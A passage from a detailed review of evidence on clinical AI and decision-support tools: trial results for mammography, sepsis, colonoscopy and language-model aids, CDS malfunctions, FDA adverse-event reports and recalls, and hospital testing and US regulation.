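| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
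| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Screening found 29% more cancers in the AI group (95% CI 9% to 51%), with 44% fewer readings, although this does not show how many hours were saved. The AI group had only seven more false positives, so nearly all of the additional recalls found a cancer.

The trial mainly tested whether using fewer human readers would lead to more missed cancers. The researchers had decided in advance to accept AI-supported reading if it raised the interval cancer rate by less than 20%. The measured rate was 12% lower, with a confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. AI-supported reading therefore met the criterion, but the trial doesn't prove that it reduces interval cancers.

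The gain in sensitivity may partly reflect overdiagnosis, which means finding cancers that would never have caused harm. The rates in the table imply about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without. Because the women were randomly assigned, both groups should have started with about the same number of cancers. Yet AI-supported reading found 76 more at screening, and only about 11 fewer appeared later. Apart from chance differences between the groups, the other 65 or so must be cancers that would have surfaced after more than two years, or never. The sensitivity calculation counts all of them as successes, even though overdiagnosis exposes women to unnecessary treatment.

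The types of cancer found give mixed evidence on overdiagnosis. AI-supported reading did not find more low-grade in situ cancers, which are the usual concern, and it found 21 more invasive cancers of subtypes with a poorer outlook. But 33 of the 53 additional invasive cancers were grade I, the least aggressive-looking grade. Sánchez notes that none of the trial's analyses measured overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

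### What may have limited automation bias in MASAI

The MASAI radiologists had instructions to read each mammogram before turning on the software's marks, so they had usually formed their own view by then. But they could see the risk score from the start. Hernström and colleagues wanted this because they expected radiologists to look harder at high-scoring mammograms and raise fewer false alarms on low-scoring ones. A low score could also make a lone radiologist careless, but the interval cancer results suggest that any such harm was smaller than the benefit, at least on average.

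The radiologists also overruled the software often. It flagged 655 examinations as extra-high risk, and radiologists were told to recall these women unless the finding was obviously false. They recalled only 38.9% of them, or about 255. They could also refer difficult cases to a meeting of two radiologists, which they did for 3.8% of the women.

The radiologists' experience probably helped too. Fourteen of the 16 had read screening mammograms for more than five years, and 11 read over 5,000 a year. In the simulated mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, the most experienced radiologists were the hardest to mislead.

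MASAI didn't vary these features separately, so it can't show which mattered. I would be wary of assuming the same result at a hospital where junior doctors see the marks immediately. The trial also used one AI product and one make of mammography machine, in a region with a low recall rate.

The AI group had about 20% more cancers detected among the first 80,033 women, and 29% more in the whole trial. Hernström and colleagues suggest that the increase grew because radiologists learned to use the software and came to trust it, although the difference could also be due to chance.

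### Decision support for sepsis and pneumonia

Studies of sepsis alerts have had mixed results. Adams and colleagues (2022) followed TREWS, an early-warning system, at five US hospitals. Among flagged patients with sepsis, those whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours had an adjusted death rate about 3 percentage points lower than the rest, a relative reduction of almost a fifth.

All of these patients had an alert, so the TREWS study compares quick responses with slow ones, not hospitals with and without the system. Clinicians may respond faster on a quiet shift or to a patient whose sepsis is easy to recognise, and either could improve survival without the software. The researchers adjusted for differences between the patients, but could only use what was in the records.

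Downing and colleagues (2019) used a stronger design to test a simpler, rule-based alert at a US hospital. Patients who met the criteria for severe sepsis were randomly assigned to have the alert shown to staff or withheld. In both groups, a little over a third of patients had new antibiotic orders within three hours, so the alert made no measurable difference to antibiotic ordering, which it was meant to speed up. The two studies tested different software, so they can't show that the benefit of sepsis alerts disappears in better-designed studies.

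Results for pneumonia are more encouraging. *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare*, a systematic review, cites a US study by Dean and colleagues of 6,848 patients, in which decision support was associated with 38% lower odds of death within 30 days. The study was a stepped-wedge trial, in which groups of hospitals start using a tool one after another and those still waiting serve as the comparison. The review also found that tools built into clinicians' workflow tended to do better than passive alerts, which is plausible but rests on comparing studies of different tools and illnesses.

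Another study in the review shows how much a simple before-and-after comparison can exaggerate a tool's effect. Manz and colleagues used a model's predictions to prompt clinicians to talk with seriously ill patients about their care. The share of patients with such a conversation on record rose from 3.4% to 13.5%, an odds ratio of about 4.4. The adjusted odds ratio was 2.62, so much of the rise seems to have had other causes.

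### Colonoscopy without AI, after AI

Software that highlights possible growths during a colonoscopy has done well in randomized trials. These trials usually measure the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a precancerous growth. Sánchez cites a trial of 685 patients in which the rate was 54.8% with AI and 40.4% without, and another of 1,058 patients in which it was 29.1% with AI and 20.3% without.

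In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when doctors used to AI work without it, at four Polish centres between September 2021 and March 2022. The centres introduced AI in late 2021, and colonoscopies were then randomly assigned to be done with or without it (Reiss, *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors’ tumor detection skills, study finds*).

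The adenoma detection rate in colonoscopies without AI fell from 28.4% before the centres introduced the software to 22.4% afterwards, HMP Global Learning Network reports. The fall was 6.0 percentage points (95% CI 1.6 to 10.5). Budzyń and colleagues conclude that continuous exposure to AI might make doctors worse at colonoscopy without it. They also stress the limits of an observational study, according to Scimex.

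The random assignment stopped doctors from using the AI only for particular patients, but the important comparison is between two periods, which were not randomized.

Differences in patients' age and sex don't seem to explain the fall. Adenomas are much more common in older people and in men, and in this study being 60 or over multiplied the odds of finding one by 3.6. But the raw rates give an odds ratio of about 0.73 for the period after AI, and adjustment moved it further from 1, to 0.69 (95% CI 0.53 to 0.89). Other differences could still matter, such as how many patients came because of symptoms and how many for routine screening.

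Workload is another possible explanation. If the centres did more colonoscopies per day in the second period, doctors may have spent less time on each, and a hurried examination finds fewer adenomas even without any loss of skill. The second period also fell in the winter of 2021–22, when COVID-19 was disrupting hospitals. Following similar centres without AI over the same months would have helped separate these effects from the software's.

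Even if AI caused the fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill. A few months is a short time for an experienced doctor to forget what an adenoma looks like. They may instead have searched less actively because they had come to expect the software to point things out, which would probably be easier to reverse than a loss of skill.

Other evidence points the opposite way. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial about a study by Okumura and colleagues, calls the study's findings on AI-assisted colonoscopy a reassuring signal. Sánchez calls the Polish result a signal too, meaning a finding from one study that others need to confirm.

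If the effect is real, a clinic could still find more adenomas overall by using AI. Suppose AI raises the detection rate 9 to 14 percentage points above the old unaided rate, as in the two randomized trials, and the rate falls 6 points below the old one when doctors used to AI work without it. The clinic would then find more adenomas as long as it used AI in more than about 30% to 40% of colonoscopies. Patients examined when the software was unavailable would be worse off.

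The same effect could also distort a trial such as MASAI, where the radiologists rolled a die before each session to decide which group's mammograms to read. Using the same radiologists for both groups prevents differences in skill between the groups. But if using AI makes radiologists worse without it, they will find fewer cancers in the comparison group, and the AI will look better than it is. MASAI shows little sign of this, since cancer detection in the comparison group was 5.1 per 1,000 among the earlier participants and 5.0 overall.

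### Language models in clinics and emergency departments

The largest test of a language model in this section took place in 16 primary care clinics in Kenya between April and July 2025. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomized 103 clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and do much of the work of doctors there. About half had a language model in their record system that commented on their notes and showed a red alert if it classified something as wrong or harmful.

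The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, as judged by experts. It occurred in 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the language-model group and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the other group. After adjustment, however, the odds of treatment failure were 23% lower with the language model (95% CI 45% lower to 8% higher).

The raw and adjusted results point in opposite directions because the trial randomized clinicians, who were spread unevenly across the clinics. One clinic had 585 patients in the comparison group and 90 in the language-model group, while another had 401 and 1,088. If treatment fails more often at some clinics, the group with more patients there looks worse even if the software has no effect. The adjusted figure is the better guide, but it is compatible with anything from a substantial benefit to slight harm. Agweyu and colleagues conclude that any benefit is probably modest.

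The language model improved the notes, in that reviewers were more likely to rate the recorded diagnosis and treatment plan as appropriate. But antibiotic and malaria prescribing didn't measurably improve, so some of the gain may have been better writing rather than better care.

Clinicians' reactions to the red alerts may explain part of the result. Experts reviewed 1,000 of the alerts and judged 92% mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians fully followed the advice in only 19.5% of these cases and ignored it in 23.2%. The experts considered the clinician's choice unjustified in 72% of cases. The more common problem in these clinics was therefore too little reliance on good advice.

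Doctors can also stop using a tool. In a study published in *Nature Medicine*, one of two parallel emergency units ran SHAKED, a system built from several language models, for four weeks. Yesil (2026) summarises the results in *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress*. Reviewers rated 99 of 100 sampled outputs as appropriate, but the average stay was 4.9 hours in both units.

Use of SHAKED fell from 68% to 30% over the four weeks. Within each shift, the odds of a doctor opening it also fell by 28% with each additional hour worked. At that rate, a doctor who used it for 60% of patients at the start of a shift would use it for about 29% after four hours and 10% after eight.

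Yesil blames fatigue, which is plausible, but late in a shift doctors may also be handing over patients they already know, or the department may be busier. Doctors were more likely to open SHAKED for radiology consultations, so they may have learned where it was worth the time. A trial that offers software to a whole unit measures the effect of having it available, and that effect shrinks as fewer doctors open it.

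*Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) describes a small randomized trial, released as a medRxiv preprint, that shows which errors doctors catch when they use a language model's output. The researchers randomized 153 children in a paediatric emergency department and analysed 117. A language model drafted the discharge documents for 58 of the children analysed, and doctors edited 48 of those drafts before signing.

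| Error in the draft | Errors | Corrected by doctors | Left in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement with no support in the record | 22 | 18 | 4 |
| Abbreviation expanded wrongly | 22 | 6 | 16 |

Doctors missed 20 of the 44 errors, although they had edited most of the drafts. A doctor who has just treated the child can notice an invented statement fairly easily, but a wrongly expanded abbreviation can look like ordinary medical language, and the doctor has to check the original note to find the mistake.

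Reviewers found no error with serious consequences in any of the 117 final records, and families understood the two kinds of document about equally well. But the trial was too small to rule out rare harm. If none of 58 drafts leads to such an error, the true rate could still be about 5%.

### Why large harm and net benefit can both be real

Experiments with planted errors include a much larger share of flawed advice than trials in patient care may have. In the vignette trial of AI-trained doctors in Pakistan, half the cases had flawed advice, and doctors' scores on those cases fell by perhaps 28 points. If only 4% of the advice were flawed, roughly the share of unsafe or inappropriate alerts in Kenya, the same loss would lower the overall average by about 1.1 points. Correct advice would offset this if it raised scores by about 1.2 points in the remaining cases. Flawed advice would be as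 harmful in each case as in the experiment, but far fewer patients would be exposed to it.

Staff in patient care also have more chances to avoid or correct a mistake. Doctors in the SHAKED study could choose not to open the software. In MASAI, a woman recalled because of a false mark had further tests before any cancer treatment. Fewer safeguards exist to correct a missed cancer, so the interval cancer results are especially important.

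A tool can harm some patients even when its net effect is beneficial. A second radiologist might have found the cancer in some of the roughly 82 women in MASAI's AI group who had interval cancers. The trial can't show which women, because nobody knows what that radiologist would have seen. It shows only that the programme as a whole missed no more cancers than the limit the researchers had set.

The balance can also change after a trial ends, for example if a new scanner or a software update makes the tool give wrong advice more often. A hospital relying on the original trial would have no warning of this unless it kept measuring the tool's errors on its own patients.

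## Malfunction reports, adverse events and recalls

Once a tool is in routine use, people usually discover its failures by chance. The best-documented cases involve rule-based alerts, because investigators can read the rule and see exactly where it failed.

### Four faulty alerts at a Boston hospital

In *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions*, Wright, Hickman and colleagues (2016) investigated four malfunctions at Brigham and Women's Hospital. The hospital had written its own record system, so the researchers could read the source code and the alert logs. They estimated how often each alert should have fired while it was faulty, using data from periods when it worked normally.

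| Alert | What went wrong | Duration | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thyroid test for patients taking amiodarone | The drug's code changed, but the rule still looked for the old one | Over three years | 9,774 alerts missing |
| Lead test for two-year-olds | Somebody added two conditions that were always false | 850 days | 176,708 alerts missing |
| All reminders | A software upgrade had a side effect | A few days | 859,182 extra alerts |
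| Antiplatelet drugs (such as aspirin) for heart disease | A separate drug classification service failed after a server restart | 19 days | 69,592 extra alerts |

The number of patients affected is smaller, because the same alert can fire several times for one patient.

Amiodarone, a heart rhythm drug, can disturb the thyroid, so the first alert suggested a yearly blood test for anyone who had taken it for at least a year. In November 2009, the drug's internal code changed from 40 to 7099, but nobody updated the alert's rule. Patients already taking amiodarone kept the old code and still triggered the alert. New patients had the new code and did not, but they wouldn't have triggered it in their first year anyway. The number of alerts fell gradually as patients with the old code stopped taking the drug and others started it. One of the researchers discovered the fault by chance in February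 2013, when the alert failed to appear during a demonstration.

The team then plotted the daily counts of all 201 active alerts and saw that the lead alert had stopped for more than two years. Backup tapes showed that somebody, probably by mistake, had added conditions about the child's sex and smoking status without specifying which values should match. The software treated the empty conditions as false, so the rule could never fire. Somebody later removed them, and neither change appeared in the hospital's change log.

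Staff noticed the other two faults almost at once. After the upgrade, the record of a healthy two-month-old boy displayed suggestions for a mammogram and a Pap smear. A missing alert is harder to notice, because a doctor who relied on the thyroid reminder would have forgotten the test. Wright and colleagues counted alerts, so their figures don't show how many patients missed a test or were harmed.

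None of these systems used machine learning. The thyroid rule was still medically correct and nobody had edited it, but it failed because another part of the record system changed. The same thing can happen just as easily to a model with dozens of inputs.

Wright and colleagues also surveyed chief medical information officers, the doctors responsible for clinical software, at other US organisations. Of the 29 who replied, 27 (93%) said they had experienced at least one malfunction, and 11 reported four or more a year. Eighteen blamed software upgrades, and 18 blamed changes to codes or data fields. Users had alerted 24 of them to faults, while only nine had found any through ongoing testing. The survey went to a mailing list, and people who had experienced a malfunction may have been more likely to reply, so the 93% isn't a reliable national figure.

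Later work suggests that the Boston faults weren't limited to software built in-house. Wright, Ai and colleagues (2018), in *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions*, found similar patterns across organisations and record systems. Wright, Nelson and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes*, describe nine cases involving how a patient takes a drug, including false and missing alerts.

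Hospitals seem to publish very few of their malfunctions. *A scoping review of rule-based clinical decision support malfunctions* (2024) searched three databases in April 2022 and found 130 malfunctions. The 11 survey respondents who reported four or more a year would together have had at least 44 a year.

### Reports to the FDA about AI devices

In the United States, manufacturers, importers and healthcare facilities must report certain problems with medical devices to the FDA, including deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions that would be likely to cause either if they happened again. The reports go into a public database called MAUDE.

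*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) examined 943 reports from 2010 to 2023, in a dataset covering 823 AI devices. Of the reports, 857 (91%) described malfunctions, 84 described injuries and two described deaths. Both people who died used a home blood glucose meter, but neither report linked the death to the meter.

The glucose meter and a laboratory machine that identifies microbes account for 594 of the reports, or 63%. Babic and colleagues say that fewer than five devices account for more than 98%, but this doesn't seem to match their table, where the four largest product types add up to 82%. By either figure, most of the reports concern products quite unlike a sepsis score or a mammogram reader.

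The number of reports doesn't reliably show how safe a product is. A manufacturer may have many reports because it sells more units or reports more conscientiously, and some of the glucose meter reports are about user errors, such as using an expired test strip. A platform for remote heart monitoring had only two reports, but both were about alleged failures to send emergency alerts to the right people.

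The reports also omit much of what an investigator would need. None of the 943 gave the location of the event, and 32% had no date, compared with about 22% for medical devices in general. Location matters for AI because a model can work at one hospital and fail at another.

Even the recorded event type can be misleading. In January 2019, an analysis of a patient's scan found no heart problem. The patient then developed serious chest pain, and a later scan showed that the first result was wrong. The manufacturer investigated and blamed a mistake by a human analyst, not the software, but the database still records the event as an injury under an AI device.

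The Reuters investigation *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026) found at least 1,401 reports between 2021 and October 2025 about devices on the FDA's list of AI products. At least 115 of them, or 8%, mention problems with software, algorithms or programming. The others may concern a hardware fault, or a software fault that the person reporting it didn't recognise.

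### How often manufacturers recall AI devices

A recall is stronger evidence of a fault than a report because the manufacturer is acting on a problem. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) linked 60 of 950 AI devices (6.3%) to 182 recalls. Diagnostic or measurement errors caused 109 of these recalls, and 44 involved a delay or loss of function.

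Of the 182 recalls, 79 (43%) came within a year of clearance, about twice the share for all devices cleared by the same route. This compares how early the recalls came, not how many devices were recalled, although Reuters describes it as twice the recall rate. Part of the difference may arise because many AI devices are too new to have had a late recall. The researchers allowed for this in a survival analysis and estimated that manufacturers recall 3.4% of AI devices in the first year and 8.2% within five years, so the first year would still account for about two fifths of the devices recalled in the first five.

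Most AI devices reach the market through the 510(k) route, which requires the manufacturer to show that a product is equivalent to an existing one but doesn't require a prospective test on patients. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025) examined 903 devices authorised by August 2024. Manufacturers had recalled 43 of them (4.8%), after a median of 1.2 years. The public summaries reported a clinical performance study for 13 of the 43 recalled devices (30%) and 492 of the other 860 (57%).

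Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, analysed the same devices further:

| Group | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical study reported | 505 | 13 (2.6%) |
| Summary says there was no clinical study | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
| Summary doesn't say | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |
| Software only | 664 | 14 (2.1%) |
| Software combined with hardware | 239 | 29 (12.1%) |

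Devices without a clinical study were three times as likely to be on the recall list, but the lack of testing may not explain all of this difference. The last two rows show that two thirds of the recalled devices included hardware, which can fail for reasons unrelated to an algorithm. If scanner manufacturers are also less likely to report clinical studies, hardware accounts for some of the difference.

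After adjusting for hardware and other features, Ren and colleagues estimate that a typical radiology device with hardware has a 4.9% chance of recall within a year if it had no clinical study and a 3.7% chance if it had one. The 95% credible intervals are very wide, at 1.6% to 16.8% and 1.2% to 12.7%. Devices whose summaries don't say whether there was a study had 1.39 times the hazard of recall of devices with one (0.84 to 3.52). Ren and colleagues count this as evidence of higher risk because their standard was an 80% probability that the ratio exceeds 1, but many researchers would call it inconclusive.

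Lee and colleagues report a stronger association, with 2.8 times the odds of recall for devices without reported validation (95% CI 1.6 to 4.7). They adjusted for company type, clearance period and medical specialty, but not for hardware. They also found that publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recalls. They suggest that investors may push these companies to launch too soon. Another possible explanation is that large companies sell more units, so more people can find a fault.

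Clinical testing may well prevent some recalls, but these studies don't establish how many. They also provide little evidence about drift, since a manufacturer may correct a model in a routine update without ever announcing a recall. Ren and colleagues found that the problems most often recorded for recalled devices involved use (12 devices), software (11) and output (10). A device could have more than one problem.

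### A sinus surgery system and a heart monitor

The most serious recent allegations concern the TruDi Navigation System, which shows surgeons where their instruments are during sinus operations. According to Reuters, the FDA had received eight reports about the system in the roughly three years before its maker announced in 2021 that it was adding machine learning. By November 2025, the FDA had received at least 100 more, and at least ten people had been injured. Most of the injury reports involve allegations that the system showed surgeons the wrong position for their instruments.

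Two patients who had strokes after sinus operations in 2022 and 2023 are suing Acclarent, which sold TruDi. They allege that the system misdirected the surgeon, that a carotid artery was injured, and that the AI contributed. One suit also claims that Acclarent set a goal of only 80% accuracy for some of the new technology. Acclarent denies the allegations and says it only distributed the system. Its owner, Integra LifeSciences, says there is no credible evidence linking the device or its AI to any injury.

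The FDA received the reports and the patients filed the suits, but Reuters couldn't verify the allegations, and both cases were still in progress when it published its investigation in February 2026. The same surgeon performed both operations, so the two cases are less independent than two cases from different hospitals would be.

Reports rose from about three a year to about 25, but this doesn't show that problems became more common per operation, because the number of operations with TruDi isn't public. If surgeons used it about nine times as often after 2021, the rate of reports per operation would be unchanged. The lawsuits and publicity might also have prompted more people to report problems.

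It is equally unclear which part of the system would be at fault. Acclarent said the machine learning identifies parts of the patient's anatomy and calculates the shortest valid path between two points. Most of the injury reports are about the position of the instruments, which a navigation system has to track with or without AI. The injuries could have been caused by the model, the tracking or how the surgeon used the display, or they could be ordinary complications of surgery.

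At least 16 reports claimed that Medtronic's AI-assisted implantable heart monitors had failed to recognise abnormal rhythms or pauses. None mentioned an injury. Medtronic told Reuters that it had reviewed all 16 and found that the device had missed only one abnormal rhythm. The company attributed some of the others to the display of data, and had told the FDA that some involved "user confusion".

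Medtronic attributes one failure to the detection and others to the surrounding software or its use. This is plausible because a doctor looking at an incomplete display can't easily tell whether the algorithm missed something. But Medtronic declined to explain every incident fully, and no independent finding supports or contradicts its account.

### Failures that produce no report

In the Boston cases, investigators could work out what had happened because they had the code, the logs and the backups. A report to the FDA usually includes none of these. It can show that a kind of failure may exist, but not how common it is, because nobody records how many times staff used the device without trouble.

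Automation bias is especially unlikely to appear in malfunction reports. If a radiologist overlooks a cancer because the software didn't mark it, the hospital may later record a missed cancer. The radiologist may not know that the missing mark made a difference, and the software hasn't obviously malfunctioned, since nobody expects it to find every cancer.

Drift is hard to report for a similar reason. Suppose a sepsis tool used to catch 80 of every 100 cases and now catches 70. Each of the ten additional missed cases looks like one of the 20 it already missed. Babic and colleagues make the same point about calibration, since a patient given an 80% risk may turn out to be healthy even if the prediction was sound.

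Staff may also stop using a poor tool without telling anyone. Babic and colleagues give the hypothetical example of triage software that doctors ignore because they find it useless, which would create no reportable event. They suggest that manufacturers send the FDA quarterly updates on changes to training data and conditions of use, along with performance checks. In August 2026, the FDA asked for public comment on how to monitor devices that use generative AI after they reach the market.

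Better device reports would still leave out the many decision support tools that aren't regulated medical devices. If a hospital's own reminder rule stops firing, there may be no manufacturer to file a report, and the hospital may be the only organisation with the logs needed to detect the failure.

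## What hospitals check and what the rules require

A hospital can't count on public reports to reveal that a tool is failing its patients, so its own testing is important. The most detailed national figures on such testing come from the United States, where the American Hospital Association (AHA) surveys hospitals about their information technology.

### What US hospitals say they test

Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025) analysed two years of the AHA survey in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*. The figures include any predictive model that shows its output in the health record, including older statistical scores such as APACHE IV, which estimates the risk of death in intensive care. The rows on testing and monitoring show shares of the hospitals that use such models.

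| | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Use predictive models | 66% | 71% |
| Tested all or most models for accuracy | 63% | 71% |
| Tested some or a few for accuracy | 17% | 11% |
| Tested all or most models for bias | 44% | 57% |
| Tested some or a few for bias | 29% | 17% |
| Evaluated or monitored all or most after installation | Not asked | 58% |
| Evaluated or monitored some or a few after installation | Not asked | 20% |

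Nong and colleagues published an analysis of the 2023 survey in *Health Affairs* in January 2025. According to Healthcare Dive, they found that 65% of hospitals used predictive models. Of those, 61% tested them for accuracy on their own data and 44% tested them for bias. These figures nearly match the 2023 figures for "all or most models" in the table, so Nong and colleagues probably counted only hospitals that had tested all or most of their models. The share of hospitals that had tested at least one model rose only from 80% in 2023 to 82% in 2024, so comparing the 61% with the 82% would greatly overstate the growth in testing.

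Hospitals differ widely, which the averages don't show. The next table gives Chang and colleagues' 2024 figures. Its last three columns appear to count hospitals that tested or monitored all or most of their models.

| Type of hospital | Use models | Accuracy | Bias | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 37% | 41% | 31% | 38% |
| Part of a multi-hospital system | 86% | 76% | 62% | 62% |
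| Under 100 beds | 59% | 65% | 52% | 53% |
| 400 beds or more | 96% | 74% | 61% | 65% |
| Government-owned | 44% | 53% | 43% | 48% |
| For-profit | 69% | 83% | 83% | 81% |
| Uses the market-leading health record | 90% | 80% | 64% | 63% |
| Uses another health record | 50% | 52% | 45% | 49% |

Whether a hospital belongs to a system matters much more than its size. Multiplying the first two columns suggests that about 65% of all system hospitals use models and have tested most of them for accuracy, compared with about 15% of independent hospitals. The gap in accuracy testing widened from 22 percentage points in 2023 to 35 in 2024, perhaps partly because more independent hospitals had started using models and some had not yet tested them.

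Nong and colleagues found more local testing at hospitals with higher profit margins and at those that built their own models instead of using one from their record vendor, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*. This is consistent with the high figures for customers of the market-leading vendor. In Chang and colleagues' data, 56% of those customers also use models they developed themselves, compared with 38% of other vendors' customers, so more of them probably employ people who can run a test.

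### How much "evaluated" means

The survey asks what share of a hospital's models someone has evaluated "using data from your hospital or health system". A chain could therefore test a model at its main hospital and truthfully answer yes for all the others. That would not be local validation in the sense used here. A model's performance can vary within a network, as the first version of the Epic Sepsis Model's did across nine hospitals. For-profit hospitals reported the same evaluation rates for accuracy and bias, at 85% in 2023 and 83% in 2024. The rates may match because a few head offices answered for many hospitals.

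The question gives sensitivity and specificity as examples of accuracy, but doesn't cover how many patients the test included, how the hospital defined the outcome or how it responded to a bad result. It also applies to every kind of model. Many hospitals use predictive models for billing and scheduling, so a hospital that tested most of its models might not have tested the sepsis alert.

Some of the people who answered, typically chief information officers, did not know what their hospital had done. In 2024, 15% answered "don't know" about accuracy, 21% about bias and 18% about monitoring. If those answers are part of the total, as the percentages suggest, only about 3% of hospitals said they had tested no model for accuracy, and most respondents who couldn't report a test didn't know whether one had taken place.

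About half of the hospitals responded in 2024. Chang and colleagues weighted the answers to correct for differences in size, ownership and region, but this can't account for hospitals that didn't respond because they had little to report.

The survey also provides little information about language models, because its testing questions covered only predictive models. *Half of US hospitals to adopt generative AI by end of 2025*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that 31.5% of hospitals had generative AI in their health record by mid-2024 and another 24.7% planned to add it within a year.

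European evidence is older and concerns individual doctors. In a European Society of Radiology survey published in 2022, 276 of 690 radiologists had used AI in practice. Of the 185 who used it for diagnosis, 140 (76%) considered its results generally reliable. They were judging from daily work, and radiologists who have come to rely on a tool could easily consider it reliable even if it missed cancers. The survey also probably attracted radiologists interested in AI.

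Nong and colleagues suggested several reasons why hospitals skip testing, including cost, a lack of technical staff, no financial incentive, underestimating the harm, and a belief that nobody requires it (Association of Health Care Journalists, *Hospitals don’t always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says*).

### Which decision support the FDA regulates

That belief is largely correct in the United States, where federal rules on decision support mostly apply to the companies that make it. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, software for clinicians is exempt from regulation as a medical device if it meets four conditions. The FDA explains in its January 2026 guidance how it interprets them:

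- The software doesn't analyse medical images, or signals and patterns such as a heart tracing.
- It works from ordinary medical information, such as a diagnosis or a single laboratory result.
- It gives a professional recommendations to consider and doesn't replace the professional's judgement.
- It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation, so that they need not rely mainly on the software.

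Imaging AI fails the first condition, so it is a device. An alarm for sepsis or stroke is a device too, because it gives a specific output for an urgent decision. Drug-interaction warnings and reminders for preventive care are usually exempt. Small differences can change how a tool is regulated. The FDA doesn't intend to enforce device rules on software that predicts a patient's future risk of a heart attack or similar event from blood pressure, smoking and a few other facts, but it does intend to enforce them if the same software predicts an event within 24 hours.

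The FDA has changed how it uses automation bias to decide which decision support software to regulate. NAMSA's *FDA Releases Long-Awaited Final Guidance for Clinical Decision Support Software* describes the earlier guidance, in which the FDA warned that the bias may occur when software gives a single answer instead of a list of options. JD Supra's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* notes that the 2026 version removed the discussion of automation bias from the third condition. The FDA now tolerates a single recommendation if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Under the fourth condition, it still treats automation bias as a reason to regulate software for urgent decisions.

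In Spitzer and colleagues' experiment with radiologists, a list of five diagnoses protected them least from wrong advice, which gives some support for dropping the distinction between giving one answer and giving several.

The FDA recommends that developers of exempt software describe their data and validation results well enough for clinicians to judge whether the tool suits their patients. A doctor can learn from this description that developers tested a tool only on adults, but not how many false alerts it will produce on a particular ward.

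A manufacturer must satisfy the FDA before selling a regulated device, but the usual 510(k) route doesn't require testing the device at each hospital that buys it. The FDA's guidance is not binding, so a developer may argue for a different reading of the law.

### The end of mandatory model cards

A second set of federal rules applies to companies that sell certified health record software. In December 2023, the US health department announced what it called the first transparency requirements for predictive algorithms in such software, which supports care at more than 96% of US hospitals (HHS, 2023). Vendors had to give users a "model card" for each predictive tool they supplied. The card described the tool's intended use and patients, known risks, training data and external validation (Covington, *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program and Information Blocking*, 2026).

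Those requirements are ending. The department's health IT office, ONC, published the HTI-5 rule in October 2026, and it takes effect on 28 December. Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026) explains that the rule removes the model card and the duty to manage the risks of predictive tools. ONC had proposed removing 34 of the 60 certification requirements. After public comment it removed only 14, but it kept its proposal to drop the model card and the risk management duty.

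At the proposal stage, ONC argued that the cards had not been shown to be clinically useful, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability*. ONC also cited the White House's policy of deregulating AI. TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule* reports that the AHA disagreed and asked ONC to keep the decision support requirements as they were.

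The cards were better suited to a hospital's informatics team than to doctors at the bedside, and ONC may be right that few doctors read them. An informatics team could have used a card to find out what a vendor meant by sepsis or which patients it had trained the model on. Epic's customers would have benefited from knowing early that its first sepsis model learned from billing codes. About 80% of the hospitals that use predictive models have at least one from their record vendor, so the cards covered the most common source of these tools.

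Hospitals can still demand the same information in a contract. Commenters warned ONC that providers would have to verify capabilities themselves and negotiate to keep what the rules used to guarantee. ONC replied that customers probably already pay for these functions and may now see what each one costs. A large health system can probably insist on a model card, but an independent hospital with 50 beds has less bargaining power and is also less likely to have tested the model.

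National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* notes that vendors may have other duties under customer contracts, FDA requirements and laws against discrimination. A 2024 federal rule against discrimination also required hospitals that receive federal funds to make reasonable efforts, from May 2025, to identify decision support tools that use inputs such as race, sex or age and to reduce the risk of discrimination. It did not require hospitals to measure the tools' accuracy.

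### Accreditation guidance

The Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, comes closer to asking for a local test. In September 2025, it issued guidance on the responsible use of AI with the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems, technology companies and others. The guidance advises hospitals to put someone in charge of AI, ask vendors how they tested a tool, assess it for bias, train staff and keep monitoring the tool's quality after installation. It also encourages them to report safety events confidentially.

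The Joint Commission's guidance addresses the right organisations, since hospitals choose the tools and decide how staff use them. But the guidance is voluntary, and it was not a condition of accreditation when it was issued. A hospital could satisfy much of it with a committee and a policy. In the 2024 AHA survey, 66% of hospitals that used models already had a committee or task force accountable for evaluating them, and 74% named more than one accountable body. The survey doesn't show whether these committees ever stopped a tool from going live.

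### The European Union's AI Act

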